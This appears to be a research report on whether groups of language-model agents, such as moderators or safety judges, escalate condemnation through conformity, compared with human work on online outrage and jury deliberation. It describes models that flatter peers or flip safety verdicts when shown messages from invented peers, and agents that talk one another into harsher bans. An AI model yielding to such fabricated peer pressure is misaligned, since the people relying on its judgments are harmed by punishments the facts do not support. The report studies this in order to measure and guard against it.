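# Escalation of moral condemnation in groups of language-model agents

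## What escalation of moral condemnation means and how to measure it

Escalation of moral condemnation occurs when interacting with one another leads members of a group to judge a wrong more harshly, or punish the wrongdoer more severely, than they would alone. People who discuss a wrong together, online or on a jury, often become angrier and demand harsher penalties. Language models now make some of the same judgments, sometimes in groups. The question is whether these groups also escalate, simply because their members agree with one another.

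Suppose that software agents write and moderate an online reference work. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) sets out rules for such a site, with penalties that rise from a warning to a limit on how often a contributor may act, then a loss of privileges, and finally a ban. Five agents review a contributor who has, for the third time, cited a source that does not support the claim next to it. On their own, two would send a warning and three would limit the contributor's posting for a week. But they read one another's reviews first. One writes that false citations are serious. The next agrees and adds that readers trust the site. A third agrees with both and calls the citations a pattern of deception. By the end, all five want a ban, though none would have proposed one alone and no new facts about the contributor have come up.

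Few experiments have looked for this whole sequence. Most measured only part of it, such as how often a model changes its answer when others disagree, so it matters which part each one measured.

### Agents and the pull towards agreement

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. In this report, an agent is a language model that acts or speaks in a running exchange, often with other models. It receives the case and any messages from the others as text, then writes a reply. In deliberation, agents or people see one another's views on a case and may revise their own.

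*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses a simple set-up. Two agents take turns stating one of five verdicts and defending it in at most two paragraphs. After the first round, each must also respond to the other's points. The debate ends when their verdicts match or after four rounds.

Two tendencies that researchers have found in language models, conformity and sycophancy, are the main reasons to expect agents to talk one another into a ban. Conformity is adopting a position because others hold it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter whoever it is answering, at the expense of its own assessment. Most work on sycophancy concerns a model and its human user, but *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to debates between agents, where it means that an agent puts harmony with the others ahead of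 its job in the debate.

The two habits overlap but differ. An agent can flatter a colleague's reasoning and keep its own rating. It can also conform for the good reason that the others may know something it doesn't. Social psychologists call this informational conformity and contrast it with normative conformity, which is going along to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. Both look the same from the outside, as when an agent that said "warning" now says "ban". Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, designed tasks to tell the two apart and found that up to five of the six models they tested showed both kinds.

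### Four things that can rise

In the story of the false citations, everything rose at once. It need not.

Condemnation can escalate through angrier wording. Moral outrage is anger at a perceived moral wrong, joined to a wish to blame or punish. For agents, the term here refers only to what their text expresses and doesn't imply that a model feels anything. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained a program on 26,000 tweets to recognise outrage. They counted a tweet as outrage only if it responded to a perceived moral violation, expressed emotions such as anger, disgust or contempt, and sought to blame someone, hold them responsible or punish them. The program's output correlated only weakly with that of a program for detecting negative sentiment in general (a rank correlation of 0.11). Counting gloomy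 or hostile words in agents' posts is therefore not enough to measure outrage.

A judge's verdict can change without a change in severity, though the two often change together. A verdict is a judgment, usually a yes or a no, of whether someone did wrong or whether content breaks a rule. Severity is how bad judges rate an act, or how large a penalty they propose, on a stated scale. Hu and Qu (2026) recorded both in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*. In one example, six models judged the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" Alone, all six called it safe. Each then read a message in which six invented peers called it unsafe, and all six changed their verdict. Three also raised their severity rating from 0 to 8 out of 10, and a fourth went from 0 to 6. The verdicts alone would not show that the other two models kept their original ratings, 0 for Llama-3.1-8B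 and 3 for Qwen2.5-32B.

Severity can refer to how wrong an act seems or how much punishment it seems to deserve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) combines ratings of both into one condemnation score, which it keeps separate from ratings of harm. That is reasonable for studying how emotion shifts moral judgment, but a rise in the score doesn't show which of the two ratings increased. The choice of scale also matters. Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, reports that people agree closely when they rate outrage on a bounded scale but vary widely when they have to convert it into money. A group that rates a defendant's conduct a 4 might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million. An experiment that lets agents name any fine will probably produce noisier results than one that asks for a number up to ten, though this is a guess for models.

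Sanctions come last. A sanction is a penalty that a group actually imposes on someone for a deviation, such as a fine, a ban or lost points. Agents may propose harsh measures without adopting them. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write and vote on the laws of a simulated fishery. When there was too little fish for everyone, the agents readily drafted laws that removed members from the group, then frequently voted them down. These removals were a response to shortage, not a punishment, so they are not a direct example of condemnation. Still, counting drafts instead of actual removals would have made the group seem much more willing to remove members than it was. Even an adopted rule may not lead to a penalty. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), deliberating agents passed a rule that every player must contribute at least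 1% of their wealth each round. Enforcement was supposedly automatic, but nothing in the simulation enforced the rule, so agents read it and decided whether to comply.

Condemnation can also escalate when sanctions become more frequent but not more severe. For example, moderators who never impose more than a one-day ban have still escalated if they start banning twice as many contributors. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, a study of people, recommends that experiments on punishment account for both frequency and severity.

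### A worked example

The severity shift is a group's rating of a violation after deliberation minus the median (the middle value) of its members' ratings beforehand. For example, suppose five agents separately rate a violation 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 10 (as bad as it gets). Their median is 6, so if the group settles on 8 after deliberating, the severity shift is 8 − 6 = +2. A negative number means the group shifted towards leniency. The term comes from *Deliberating about Dollars*, in which Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) found that mock juries awarded more money than their median juror had favoured before deliberation.

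In another example, the same agents judge a trivial offence. Their opening ratings are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, with a median of 2, and the group settles on 1, a shift of −1. This is group polarization, in which a group moves further in the direction its members already leaned after they discuss an issue. If 5 is the neutral point, these agents leaned towards leniency and then became more lenient.

But the first group also polarized, since it leaned harsh and became harsher. The +2 alone therefore fits two explanations. Discussion could favour harshness, or it could favour whatever the group already thought, which in this case was that the act was bad. Only the trivial case separates the two, because judgments there would become harsher under the first explanation and more lenient under the second.

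| Opening ratings | Median | Group rating | Shift | What it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 8 | +2 | Polarization, or a general push towards severity |
| 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | Convergence only |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | Polarization towards leniency |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 4 | +2 | A general push towards severity |

The second row shows convergence. The agents began three points apart and ended in complete agreement, but the group is no harsher than its median member was at the start. Convergence concerns the spread of opinions, while escalation concerns their level. Much research on agents measures agreement, but a finding that agents conform does not show that they escalate. One experiment suggests that convergence can even work against escalation. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested for polarization in discussions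 among agents and found an average movement of −0.09 scale points over 24 configurations. The standard deviation was 0.56, and individual configurations moved in both directions. When the researchers added pressure to conform, the shift fell by a further 0.23 points, as they had predicted.

In the first row, one agent started at 8, so conformity alone could produce the whole +2 if the other four adopted that agent's view. If the group had settled on 9, conformity in the strict sense could not explain it, because no agent started there. The ban in the false-citations story is of this second kind, because at least one agent had to take a harsher position than any opening view before the others could agree on it.

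Escalation can be a justified change of mind. Suppose the agent who opened with 8 had checked the citation and found that the source does not exist. It tells the others, who check too and move to 8. The discussion caused a shift of +2, so this is escalation by the definition, even though it is what one would want from a discussion. A researcher can distinguish this from mere agreement by giving the discovery to agents working alone. If they reach 8 by themselves, the discussion passed on information. If they stay at 6 and move only on hearing that others said 8, they were following the others.

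Agreement among peers that an act is serious is some evidence that it is, but weaker evidence when their judgments aren't independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a large panel of model judges is equivalent to only about 2.3 to 3.1 independent votes, depending on the data, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. The measurements come from questions with known answers, not moral cases. If moral judgments behave similarly, an agent that treats eight agreeing peers as eight independent judges gives their agreement too much weight.

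### The hypothesis in four premises

The claim that groups of agents escalate by agreeing with one another comes apart into four premises.

1. Agents adopt one another's positions.
2. They yield more readily to condemnation than to leniency.
3. The movement continues over rounds of discussion.
4. Harsher words become harsher sanctions.

Each is an empirical claim that could fail while the others hold, and the sections that follow test all four.

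Adoption alone produces convergence, and the group could end up anywhere in the range where its members began. The movement would have a direction if agents yielded more to condemnation than to leniency. Sunstein and colleagues attribute the severity shift in human juries to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for higher awards have an advantage in discussion. Agents might have a similar asymmetry, or they might yield to accusations whether or not any argument comes with them. A group that starts out harsh could escalate through polarization, without the premise that agents yield more to condemnation. That premise is needed for the stronger claim that discussion pushes condemnation upwards even when the agents begin by thinking the matter trivial.

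The premise about rounds distinguishes a single jump from a spiral. If agents move once to the harshest view already expressed and then stop, the outcome can be no harsher than the harshest opening view. In a spiral, some agent has to keep proposing something harsher. Some evidence suggests this could happen. All the leading models tested in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) conformed, but they did so readily only when the suggested answer was close to their own, and hardly at all when it was far away. The paper concludes that a series of small, plausible steps could lead a model to an answer it would have rejected if asked to accept it all at once. Similarly, an agent that refuses to move from a warning to a ban might accept a week's limit, then a month's, then a suspension. The experiment tested conformity, not punishment, so this is only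 an extrapolation. A debate that ends as soon as the verdicts match can't test it fully, because it doesn't show how two agents change the penalty after they agree.

The last premise matters most in practice, because without it the discussion is unpleasant but the contributor with the false citations keeps posting.

### What a sound test compares

A sound test starts with a solo baseline, judgments collected from the same models without any contact with others. This shows the model prior, the answer a model tends to give on its own. If each of the five reviewers would have banned the contributor when asked alone, a unanimous ban is not escalation, however alarming the transcript is. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares ratings of moral dilemmas from the same models alone and in pairs. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, several solo answers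 per model make a better baseline than one.

A baseline alone is not enough, because agents in a discussion get the question again as well as hearing from others. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) shows how misleading a baseline alone can be. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, one model answering once was right 25.6% of the time. Ten copies of it that debated over three rounds and then voted were right 58.8% of the time. Ten copies that revised their answers over the same rounds without seeing anyone else's, and then voted, were right 61.0% of the time. The gain therefore came from revising and voting, and seeing peers' answers added nothing.

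Models change their answers about as readily on multiple-choice questions. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had models answer once, then showed them responses from six invented peers and asked again. When all six peers said only that they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers.

So a test of escalation needs a second round in which the agents are asked again without seeing their peers' opinions, and Hu and Qu included one in their study of safety panels. In the worked example, the agents open with a median of 6 and the group finishes at 8. Suppose the same agents give a median of 7 when asked only to look at the case again. Then one point of the shift came from being asked twice, and the other agents' opinions account for the remaining point.

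The cases must include some that agents initially judge leniently and some that they initially judge harshly, for the reason given in the table. The initial ratings should also leave room to rise. If agents working alone already rate a violation 9, their ratings cannot rise much in a group. Two of the six models in Hu and Qu's study were near the top of the severity scale before any peer had accused anyone, and we cannot tell from flat results in models like these whether they resist pressure.

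### Escalation and error

A heavier penalty after discussion may be the right one. The agents may have been too lenient on their own, through carelessness or because each saw only part of the record, and the discussion may have corrected that. The study of shared condemnation in people warns that condemnation could escalate "beyond the optimal level". If an optimal level exists, a group can also start below it. In Rehm's fishery, restraint was the mistake, because the votes against removing members doomed the whole community.

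A study therefore needs to measure accuracy separately from escalation. Qu and colleagues score harmful revisions, from a right answer to a wrong one, separately from beneficial revisions, from wrong to right. They can do this because their questions have answer keys. Without a key, separating the two is unlikely to work. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) looked for a way to filter out the harmful revisions after the fact and found that this required knowing which answers had been correct in the first place.

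Moral cases seldom have an answer key, but researchers can include items that nearly everyone regards as harmless, such as the fish question, and count false alarms, where a judge calls a harmless item harmful. They also have to count missed harms, or the test will reward leniency. In games with contributions and penalties, researchers can also look for antisocial punishment, which means punishing those who cooperate or contribute rather than those who break the norm. They can identify such a penalty as misdirected without settling how large a proper one would be.

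Errors of this kind can occur without escalation. If five agents each rate a harmless joke at 8, discuss it, and still rate it at 8, the severity shift is zero.

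## How outrage spreads among people online

The concern that agents might intensify one another's outrage comes from observing people do this, especially on social media. Psychologists attribute much of the growth of outrage there to two kinds of learning. Most of their research measures the wording of posts, and no one in these studies has to agree on a penalty, as a jury does. The research therefore provides evidence about how condemnation becomes stronger and more common, but very little about penalties.

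### Learning from approval and learning by example

Suppose a woman whose posts usually get five likes writes an angry one about an airline that dragged a passenger off a plane, and it gets ten. The next time something offends her, she is a little more likely to write angrily, and if that post does well too, the habit grows. This is reinforcement learning, in which approval for an action makes the action more likely. In the standard theory, people learn from the prediction error, which is the difference between the approval they expected and the approval they got. Once she expects ten likes, getting ten produces no prediction error, so she learns nothing more from it.

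A newcomer to the same network can start posting angrily sooner, before anyone has rewarded him for it. He scrolls through his feed, sees that most people write angrily, and assumes that is how people talk there, so his first post is angry too. This is norm learning, in which people work out from others' behaviour what is usual or acceptable and then match it.

Brady and colleagues tested for both in their 2021 study of Twitter. Their outrage classifier agreed with human labels on 75% of tweets, and replacing one of eight expert annotators with it left the panel's reliability almost unchanged (0.87 against 0.88). They ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about the 2018 Senate hearings on the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh, and the rest about a less partisan topic, the removal of a United Airlines passenger from an overbooked plane.

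The researchers compared each user's outrage on one day with the likes and shares that the user's outraged tweets had received the day before. They adjusted for how much the person tweeted, how many followers they had, how outraged they had been over the past week and how much approval their other tweets got. When feedback for outrage doubled, outrage rose by 2 to 3% the next day. This effect is small, since even ten doublings, from 5 likes to 5,120, would raise a person's outrage by only about 22 to 34% if the same percentage applied each time. The effect may be larger for newcomers, because it was weaker for people with a longer history on Twitter, who had perhaps already learned what their followers like.

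Users in both groups expressed more outrage after receiving more approval than usual, but only the Kavanaugh users expressed less after receiving less approval than usual. Brady and colleagues suggest that people notice likes, which Twitter displays prominently, more than they notice missing ones. This would make a habit of outrage easier to pick up than to lose.

Norm learning was harder to test because measuring outrage directly in the users' networks would have meant classifying the tweets of more than 27 million accounts. The researchers used ideological extremity as a stand-in, reasoning that more extreme people express more outrage. They estimated the politics of each account in a user's network and measured how far the average was from the centre, so a network split evenly between far left and far right would count as moderate. People in more extreme networks expressed more outrage,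 whatever their own politics, with coefficients of 0.13 for the Kavanaugh users and 0.31 for the United users. Likes also had less effect on their outrage the next day (interaction coefficients of −0.02 and −0.05), perhaps because they could already see how others in their network talked. A user's own extremity did not reliably change the effect of likes.

Angry people might simply choose extreme networks, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each. They preregistered these, as they had the Twitter analyses, by recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants, all liberals, joined a mock Twitter network and scrolled through 12 tweets. One group saw nine outraged tweets among the 12, and the other saw none. Then, in each of 30 rounds, participants chose to share either an outraged or a neutral tweet and saw how many likes it earned. More likes could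 bring a bonus payment.

On the first choice, before any likes, the group with the angry feed favoured the outraged tweet by odds of nearly 5 to 1, while the group with the calm feed favoured the neutral one by 1.7 to 1. In the first experiment, outraged tweets then got most of the likes in both groups, and both groups chose them more often as the rounds went by. The odds of choosing an outraged tweet rose by about 10% a round after the calm feed and 4% after the angry one, which fits the Twitter finding that people rely less on likes where outrage is common. Some of that gap may be a ceiling effect, since people who already choose outrage most of the time have less room to increase.

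In the second experiment, tweets received likes when their tone matched the feed people had seen. People who had seen the calm feed learned to share calm tweets somewhat faster than people who had seen the angry feed learned to share angry ones. Approval and imitation therefore spread whatever a network rewards and displays, including restraint, so outrage grows only if something else favours it.

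### Misreading how angry others are

People might copy more anger than the writers of posts actually feel. Checking this requires knowing how angry the writers were. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to find political tweets with high or low outrage as people posted them. Within 15 minutes, the researchers messaged the writers to ask how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing. Other people then read the tweets without the writers' names and guessed how the writers had felt.

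On a seven-point scale, readers saw 0.59 points more outrage in tweets than the authors reported feeling in the first study (133 authors and 110 readers) and 0.58 more in the second (200 authors and 190 readers). When 350 new readers judged the second study's tweets, they overestimated outrage by 0.62 points. Readers did not overestimate happiness. Those who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated outrage more, but the correlation was weak, about 0.2. The study cannot fully separate readers who misread from authors who wrote more angrily than they felt, though the difference matters little to someone scrolling through a feed.

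The researchers then built two mock feeds from these tweets. The people who wrote the tweets in each feed had reported equal outrage, but readers had greatly overestimated the anger in one set and judged the other more accurately. In an experiment with 600 people, those who saw the overestimated tweets rated the network's collective outrage at 5.82 out of 7, against 3.53 for those who saw the other feed. Part of this difference arose because the researchers chose the first set for looking angrier than its writers felt. A more informative comparison is with readers' ratings of the same tweets read singly, which averaged 5.30. The network therefore seemed angrier than its individual tweets. The researchers infer that people give the most intense posts extra weight when they judge a group.

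Another 1,200 people saw the same feeds and answered questions about the network. Those who saw the tweets whose outrage had been overestimated thought posting outrage there was more acceptable. They also thought the network's members were more politically extreme and much colder towards opponents, rating their warmth at 16 on a thermometer scale, compared with 48 in the other condition.

People who overestimate how angry others are may learn an angrier norm. If they match that tone, they will write more angrily than the members actually feel, and if others overestimate the anger in their posts, the level can rise again. The group could then end up angrier than any of its members were at the start, which copying alone cannot achieve. This loop is a conjecture, because the experiments measured what participants believed about the network but never had them post in it.

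### Whether outraged messages travel further

Outrage would also spread if audiences rewarded it more than other messages. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues reported that each moral-emotional word in a tweet raised its expected number of retweets by about 20%, an effect they named moral contagion. They studied tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted words that appear on both moral and emotional word lists. These words include "compassion" as well as "kill" and "protest", so the count measures condemnation only loosely. The usual explanation, summarised in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, is that people share these messages to affirm their group identity, the words attract attention, and likes and ranking algorithms amplify both tendencies.

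Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the link between moral-emotional words and more sharing in the original 313,002 tweets, then applied the same method to six other collections totalling 380,471 tweets. Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in only two of the six, on COVID-19 and the Mueller investigation, and with less sharing in the #MeToo tweets. The original study's control variables could be added for only two collections, and adding them made the COVID-19 effect disappear.

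They then tested a deliberately absurd alternative, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z occur in a tweet. Higher counts predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and in five of the six the letters fitted the data better than moral-emotional words did on their own. There is no plausible reason for these letters to affect sharing, so a correlation in a huge and messy dataset can pass the usual tests without being meaningful.

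The original team responded with *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), which reports a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages and a pooled analysis of 27 studies from five laboratories. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more sharing in the replication, and the pooled average was 12 or 13%, depending on the version of the paper. These estimates are smaller than the first but clearly above zero, which counters the complaint that the effect does not generalise. They do not resolve the XYZ problem, because pooling correlations does not make them causal. Experiments by Brady and Van Bavel do more to address that problem. In five of them, with 2,498 people, including moral-emotional expressions in political messages made people more willing to share them. However, the experiments measured what people said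 they would share, which is not the same as what they actually share.

The estimated effect of moral content on sharing also depends heavily on how researchers detect that content. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, a work in progress, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) reanalysed nine of the earlier datasets with a language model instead of word lists. With the model, moral content predicted more sharing in seven of the nine. The estimate for #MeToo changed from 9% less sharing to 92% more, and the estimate for COVID-19 rose from 15% more to over three times as much. Yet the model matched human labels on 72% of tweets, compared with 68 to 70% for the word lists, and that improvement seems too small to justify such large changes. The estimates also concern moral framing after controlling for emotional wording, so they do not test outrage directly.

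People seem likely to share moralised political messages somewhat more than other messages. It is less clear whether condemnation spreads more than other moral language. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026) cites research in which condemning others increased sharing, even of misinformation. But *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* cites evidence that too much moral language reduces sharing, and *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* found that rude and disrespectful comments neither drove users away nor increased their engagement.

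### A loud minority or a local custom

A network can look furious when most of its members are not, if a few people write most of the outrage. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) compared people's guesses with figures from Reddit. Americans guessed that about 41% of accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, meaning one that a classifier predicted nine in ten people would consider severely toxic. Only 3.1% of active accounts had done so over 18 months, and those accounts wrote a third of all content on the site, toxic or not.

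The size of this minority depends heavily on the threshold for toxicity. The share of accounts rises from 3.1% to 33.1% if a comment counts when half of readers would find it severely toxic. Toxicity is also different from outrage, since an insult need not involve a moral complaint.

Alvisi, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *From toxicity to conformity*, argue that a toxic minority cannot be the whole explanation. They followed the same people across different Telegram group chats, in six datasets with 522 million messages. Most of these people were more toxic in chats where toxicity was more common. This looks like norm learning on a much larger scale than in the experiments, and again it runs in both directions. The reported correlations between changes in chat toxicity and changes in user toxicity range from 0.82 to 0.99, but the researchers grouped the data into bins first, which smooths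 out most of the differences between individuals, so the link is weaker for individual users. A chat's topic might also make everyone in it ruder without any imitation.

Temperament also plays a part. A cross-country survey, *Social media users experience more political hostility*, found that the same status-driven people are hostile both online and face to face. This is compatible with the Telegram results if some people are angrier everywhere but most still adjust to the people around them.

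Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026), in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, combined surveys with over 9 million posts and found that more hostile users were more interested in politics, knew more about it, posted more often and had more followers. Newcomers who learn the local norm from a feed therefore see a sample that leans towards hostility, even if they read each post correctly.

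When Lee and colleagues told people how few accounts post severely toxic comments, those people saw less moral decline in the country and better understood that others dislike such content too. Their general cynicism and their trust in human nature did not change.

A rise in online outrage can start outside the network. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, traced all the major shifts in hostility on Twitter during the 2020 American election year to offline events. The most hostile and like-minded networks then magnified the effects of those events. Without something like a solo baseline, which measures how each person reacts alone, people reacting to the same news can seem to be provoking one another.

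### The uses and costs of outrage

Expressing outrage signals to others that someone has broken a norm. The 2021 paper by Brady and colleagues cites research showing that outrage motivates people to punish wrongdoers, promotes cooperation and drives collective action for social change. A group whose members never expressed it would have trouble enforcing any rule, which would harm the people its rules protect.

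People can also become outraged in response to evidence. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) found more outrage in replies to misleading posts after a fact-check by other users appeared on them. The anger seems to have been directed at the posts, since replies that did not mention the fact-check scored 73% higher for outrage than those that did. At least some of this anger was a reasonable response to new information.

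But people can also become outraged before they know the facts. One episode in the classifier's training data began with a viral video in which white high school students appeared to harass a Native American man in Washington. Later footage suggested that the encounter was more complicated, and several news outlets issued retractions, but a retraction does little for someone whom thousands of strangers have already condemned.

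Outrage can also harm public debate. Burton and colleagues cite research showing that moral language can harden people's beliefs and, in extreme cases, lead them to dehumanize their opponents. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* describes research finding that condemnation in online petitions to governments fostered polarization in both Korea and the United Kingdom. *Morality in the anthropocene* compares online wrongs to fast food because they are a more extreme version of something people evolved to seek out and can hold people's attention against their better judgment. Amplifying outrage also does not help every cause or speaker equally. For example, men gain more status from anger than women do.

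Both arguments are sound but incomplete, and Brady and colleagues treat whether amplifying outrage is good or bad as a question their data can't settle. The answer depends a great deal on what people are responding to. Their anger may grow because a fact-check has exposed a falsehood, in which case they are responding to an actual wrong. It may also grow because last week's angry post got a lot of likes, which are a poor guide to how serious an offence was.

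### What agents would need

Three ingredients of the human process could exist among agents:

- Feedback that lasts. Approval changes a person's next post because the person remembers it. For an agent, praise from peers or upvotes on a network would have to persist in a memory that it consults before writing, or in training that adjusts the model itself.
- A visible peer tone. Agents would have to see how others write before they write, and take that as a guide to how they should write themselves.
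- Misreading of intensity. Agents would have to take one another's messages as harsher than the writers' own assessments. No felt anger is needed to test this. A researcher could ask one agent to rate an offence and write about it, then ask a second agent to guess the rating from the text.

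## Why human groups often punish more harshly than individuals

The best-known evidence that groups punish more harshly than their members comes from American experiments on punitive damages, which a civil jury orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensation for the harm. Unlike people who post angrily about an airline, jurors have to agree on a penalty, so researchers can compare it with the one each juror favoured beforehand. But even in those experiments groups sometimes became more lenient, and criminal juries often do.

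### Shared outrage and erratic awards

Two Alabama juries decided identical cases against the carmaker BMW, in the same court and before the same judge. One awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none, according to the book *Punitive Damages*. The juries may have disagreed about how badly BMW had behaved, or they may have been equally angry but chosen different dollar amounts to express it.

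Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, tested which of these is more likely. They recruited 899 jury-eligible people in Austin, Texas, and used 28 personal injury cases. Some participants rated how outrageous the defendant's conduct was, from 0 to 6. Others rated how severe the punishment should be, also from 0 to 6, and the rest named a sum of money. A computer then repeatedly drew twelve people's answers at random and treated the median of each twelve as the verdict of a "synthetic jury".

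In *Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade found that one synthetic jury's verdict predicted another's well on both rating scales but very poorly in dollars. The ratings were also much the same across race, age, education, wealth and gender.

Psychologists had met this problem before, when they asked people to rate the loudness of tones or the brightness of lights with numbers. People's answers vary enormously if the scale has a bottom but no top and nobody explains what any number stands for. They vary much less once people have a modulus, a reference point such as "call this tone 10". Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman point out in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* that jurors who set punitive damages have no modulus either. Two jurors can be equally angry while one thinks of $100,000 as a crushing sum and the other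 thinks of $10 million.

On a bounded scale, people's outrage predicts how much they want to punish, and other considerations have surprisingly little effect. Sunstein describes an experiment in which participants learned how likely the wrongdoing was to be detected. A penalty meant to deter should be heavier when most offenders escape, but participants chose the same penalties whatever the likelihood of detection. If people punish in proportion to their anger, a discussion that makes them angrier should also raise the penalty they want.

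### What happened when jurors deliberated

In the study that named the severity shift, Sunstein and colleagues tested whether discussion makes jurors' awards less erratic. They recruited 3,048 jury-eligible people in Phoenix, Arizona, for 509 six-person mock juries. Each juror first recorded a private judgment. Each jury then had to agree unanimously on either a sum of money or a punishment rating from 0 (none) to 8 (extremely severe).

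Dollar awards rose. In one case, a man nearly drowned because of a defectively built yacht. The median individual award was $450,000 and the median jury award was $1 million. Awards in less serious cases rose too, though by less. In 27% of cases the jury awarded at least as much as its most severe member had wanted beforehand. Sunstein gives three extreme examples, listing only five jurors for the second and third:

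| Jurors' private figures | Median | Jury's award |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000, $300,000, $2m, $10m, $10m, $10m | $6m | $15m |
| $200,000, $500,000, $2m, $5m, $10m | $2m | $50m |
| $2m, $2m, $2.5m, $50m, $100m | $2.5m | $100m |

The first two juries awarded more than any of their members' private figures, and the second jury's award was five times the highest of them. The third jury could have reached its award by giving in to its harshest member.

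Averaging could explain some of the rise. Jurors' private awards usually include a few very large figures, which pull the mean far above the median. In the third jury the mean was $31.3 million, over twelve times the median, so averaging the private awards would have produced a large severity shift even if no juror had become angrier. But averaging cannot produce an award higher than the highest private one. It would also produce smaller shifts in juries whose members began close together, whereas the researchers found that juries in rough agreement shifted as much as divided ones.

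By contrast, the jury's rating was usually higher than the median juror's when that juror favoured severe punishment, as in the yacht case, and usually lower when that juror favoured mild punishment. In one of the milder cases, a shopper fell when an escalator stopped suddenly. Jurors saw this as a genuine accident, and juries were more lenient than their members had been. Sunstein puts the turning point at a median of 4, the middle of the scale.

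Ratings polarized, while dollar awards moved towards severity even in cases that didn't trouble jurors much. Part of the difference is that dollar awards have no upper limit, whereas a jury that starts at 7 out of 8 can go up by only one point. The dollar scale also lacks a midpoint. A juror who gives a rating of 2 knows that she is on the lenient side, but one who writes down $50,000 may not know whether that is lenient or harsh, so she has no obvious side to move further towards.

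Deliberation also made dollar awards less predictable than those of individuals, which is the opposite of what one would want from a jury. Schkade and colleagues concede that, without an independent theory of the right award, they can't rule out that discussion improved the awards, though nothing in their results suggests that it did. Exxon supported the research, and large companies stand to gain from evidence that punitive awards are unreliable, so it helps that other researchers also found, in *The Plaintiff Bias in Mock Civil Jury Decision Making*, that groups awarded more money than individuals.

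### Three explanations and what they predict

Suppose that most of the six jurors in the yacht case privately favour a harsh penalty, each for one or two reasons. One has noticed that a proper inspection would have found the defect, another that the passenger might have died, and a third that a small penalty would barely affect a rich company. When they talk, each juror hears reasons she hadn't thought of, and most of these favour harshness because most of the jurors do. According to the persuasive-arguments explanation of group polarization, hearing these new reasons moves the jurors towards a harsher penalty.

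The social-comparison explanation is about how people want to appear to others and to themselves. A juror who rates the case 6 may think of herself as someone who takes safety seriously. When she finds that everyone else also said 6, her rating no longer sets her apart, so she raises it to 7, even though she has learned nothing new about the yacht.

Sunstein and colleagues attribute the rise in dollar awards to rhetorical asymmetry, meaning that it is easier to argue for a higher award than for a lower one. For instance, a juror who wants $5 million can say that a smaller sum would mean nothing to a large company, while a juror who wants $1 million has to explain why the award should stop there, and the dollar scale has no reference point to justify that amount.

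All three explanations predict that a group that leans towards harshness will become harsher. They differ about other groups:

| | Group that leans lenient | Group split evenly | People who see others' positions but not their reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive arguments | More lenient | The two sides move closer together | Little movement |
| Social comparison | More lenient | The two sides move further apart | Movement towards the approved side |
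| Rhetorical asymmetry | Less lenient, if the asymmetry is strong enough | Towards harshness | Little movement |

Most early research on polarization used groups that already leaned one way, where persuasive arguments and social comparison predict the same result. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments, with 455 undergraduates, on groups made up of two similar-sized factions that disagreed. Discussion moved the factions a long way towards each other, whereas it should have driven them apart if people mainly wanted to stand out on their own faction's side. The groups as a whole still polarized, but only slightly by comparison. The factions converged less on widely discussed topics, as one would expect if persuasive arguments cause the shifts, because people have already heard most of the arguments on those topics.

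*Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts* (1984) also supports the role of arguments. The number and persuasiveness of the arguments people exchanged both affected the shift, so five moderately persuasive reasons for a fine can apparently shift a group more than one can. A version of the theory in which people average the strength of the arguments they hear was therefore incomplete, because it ignores the number of arguments.

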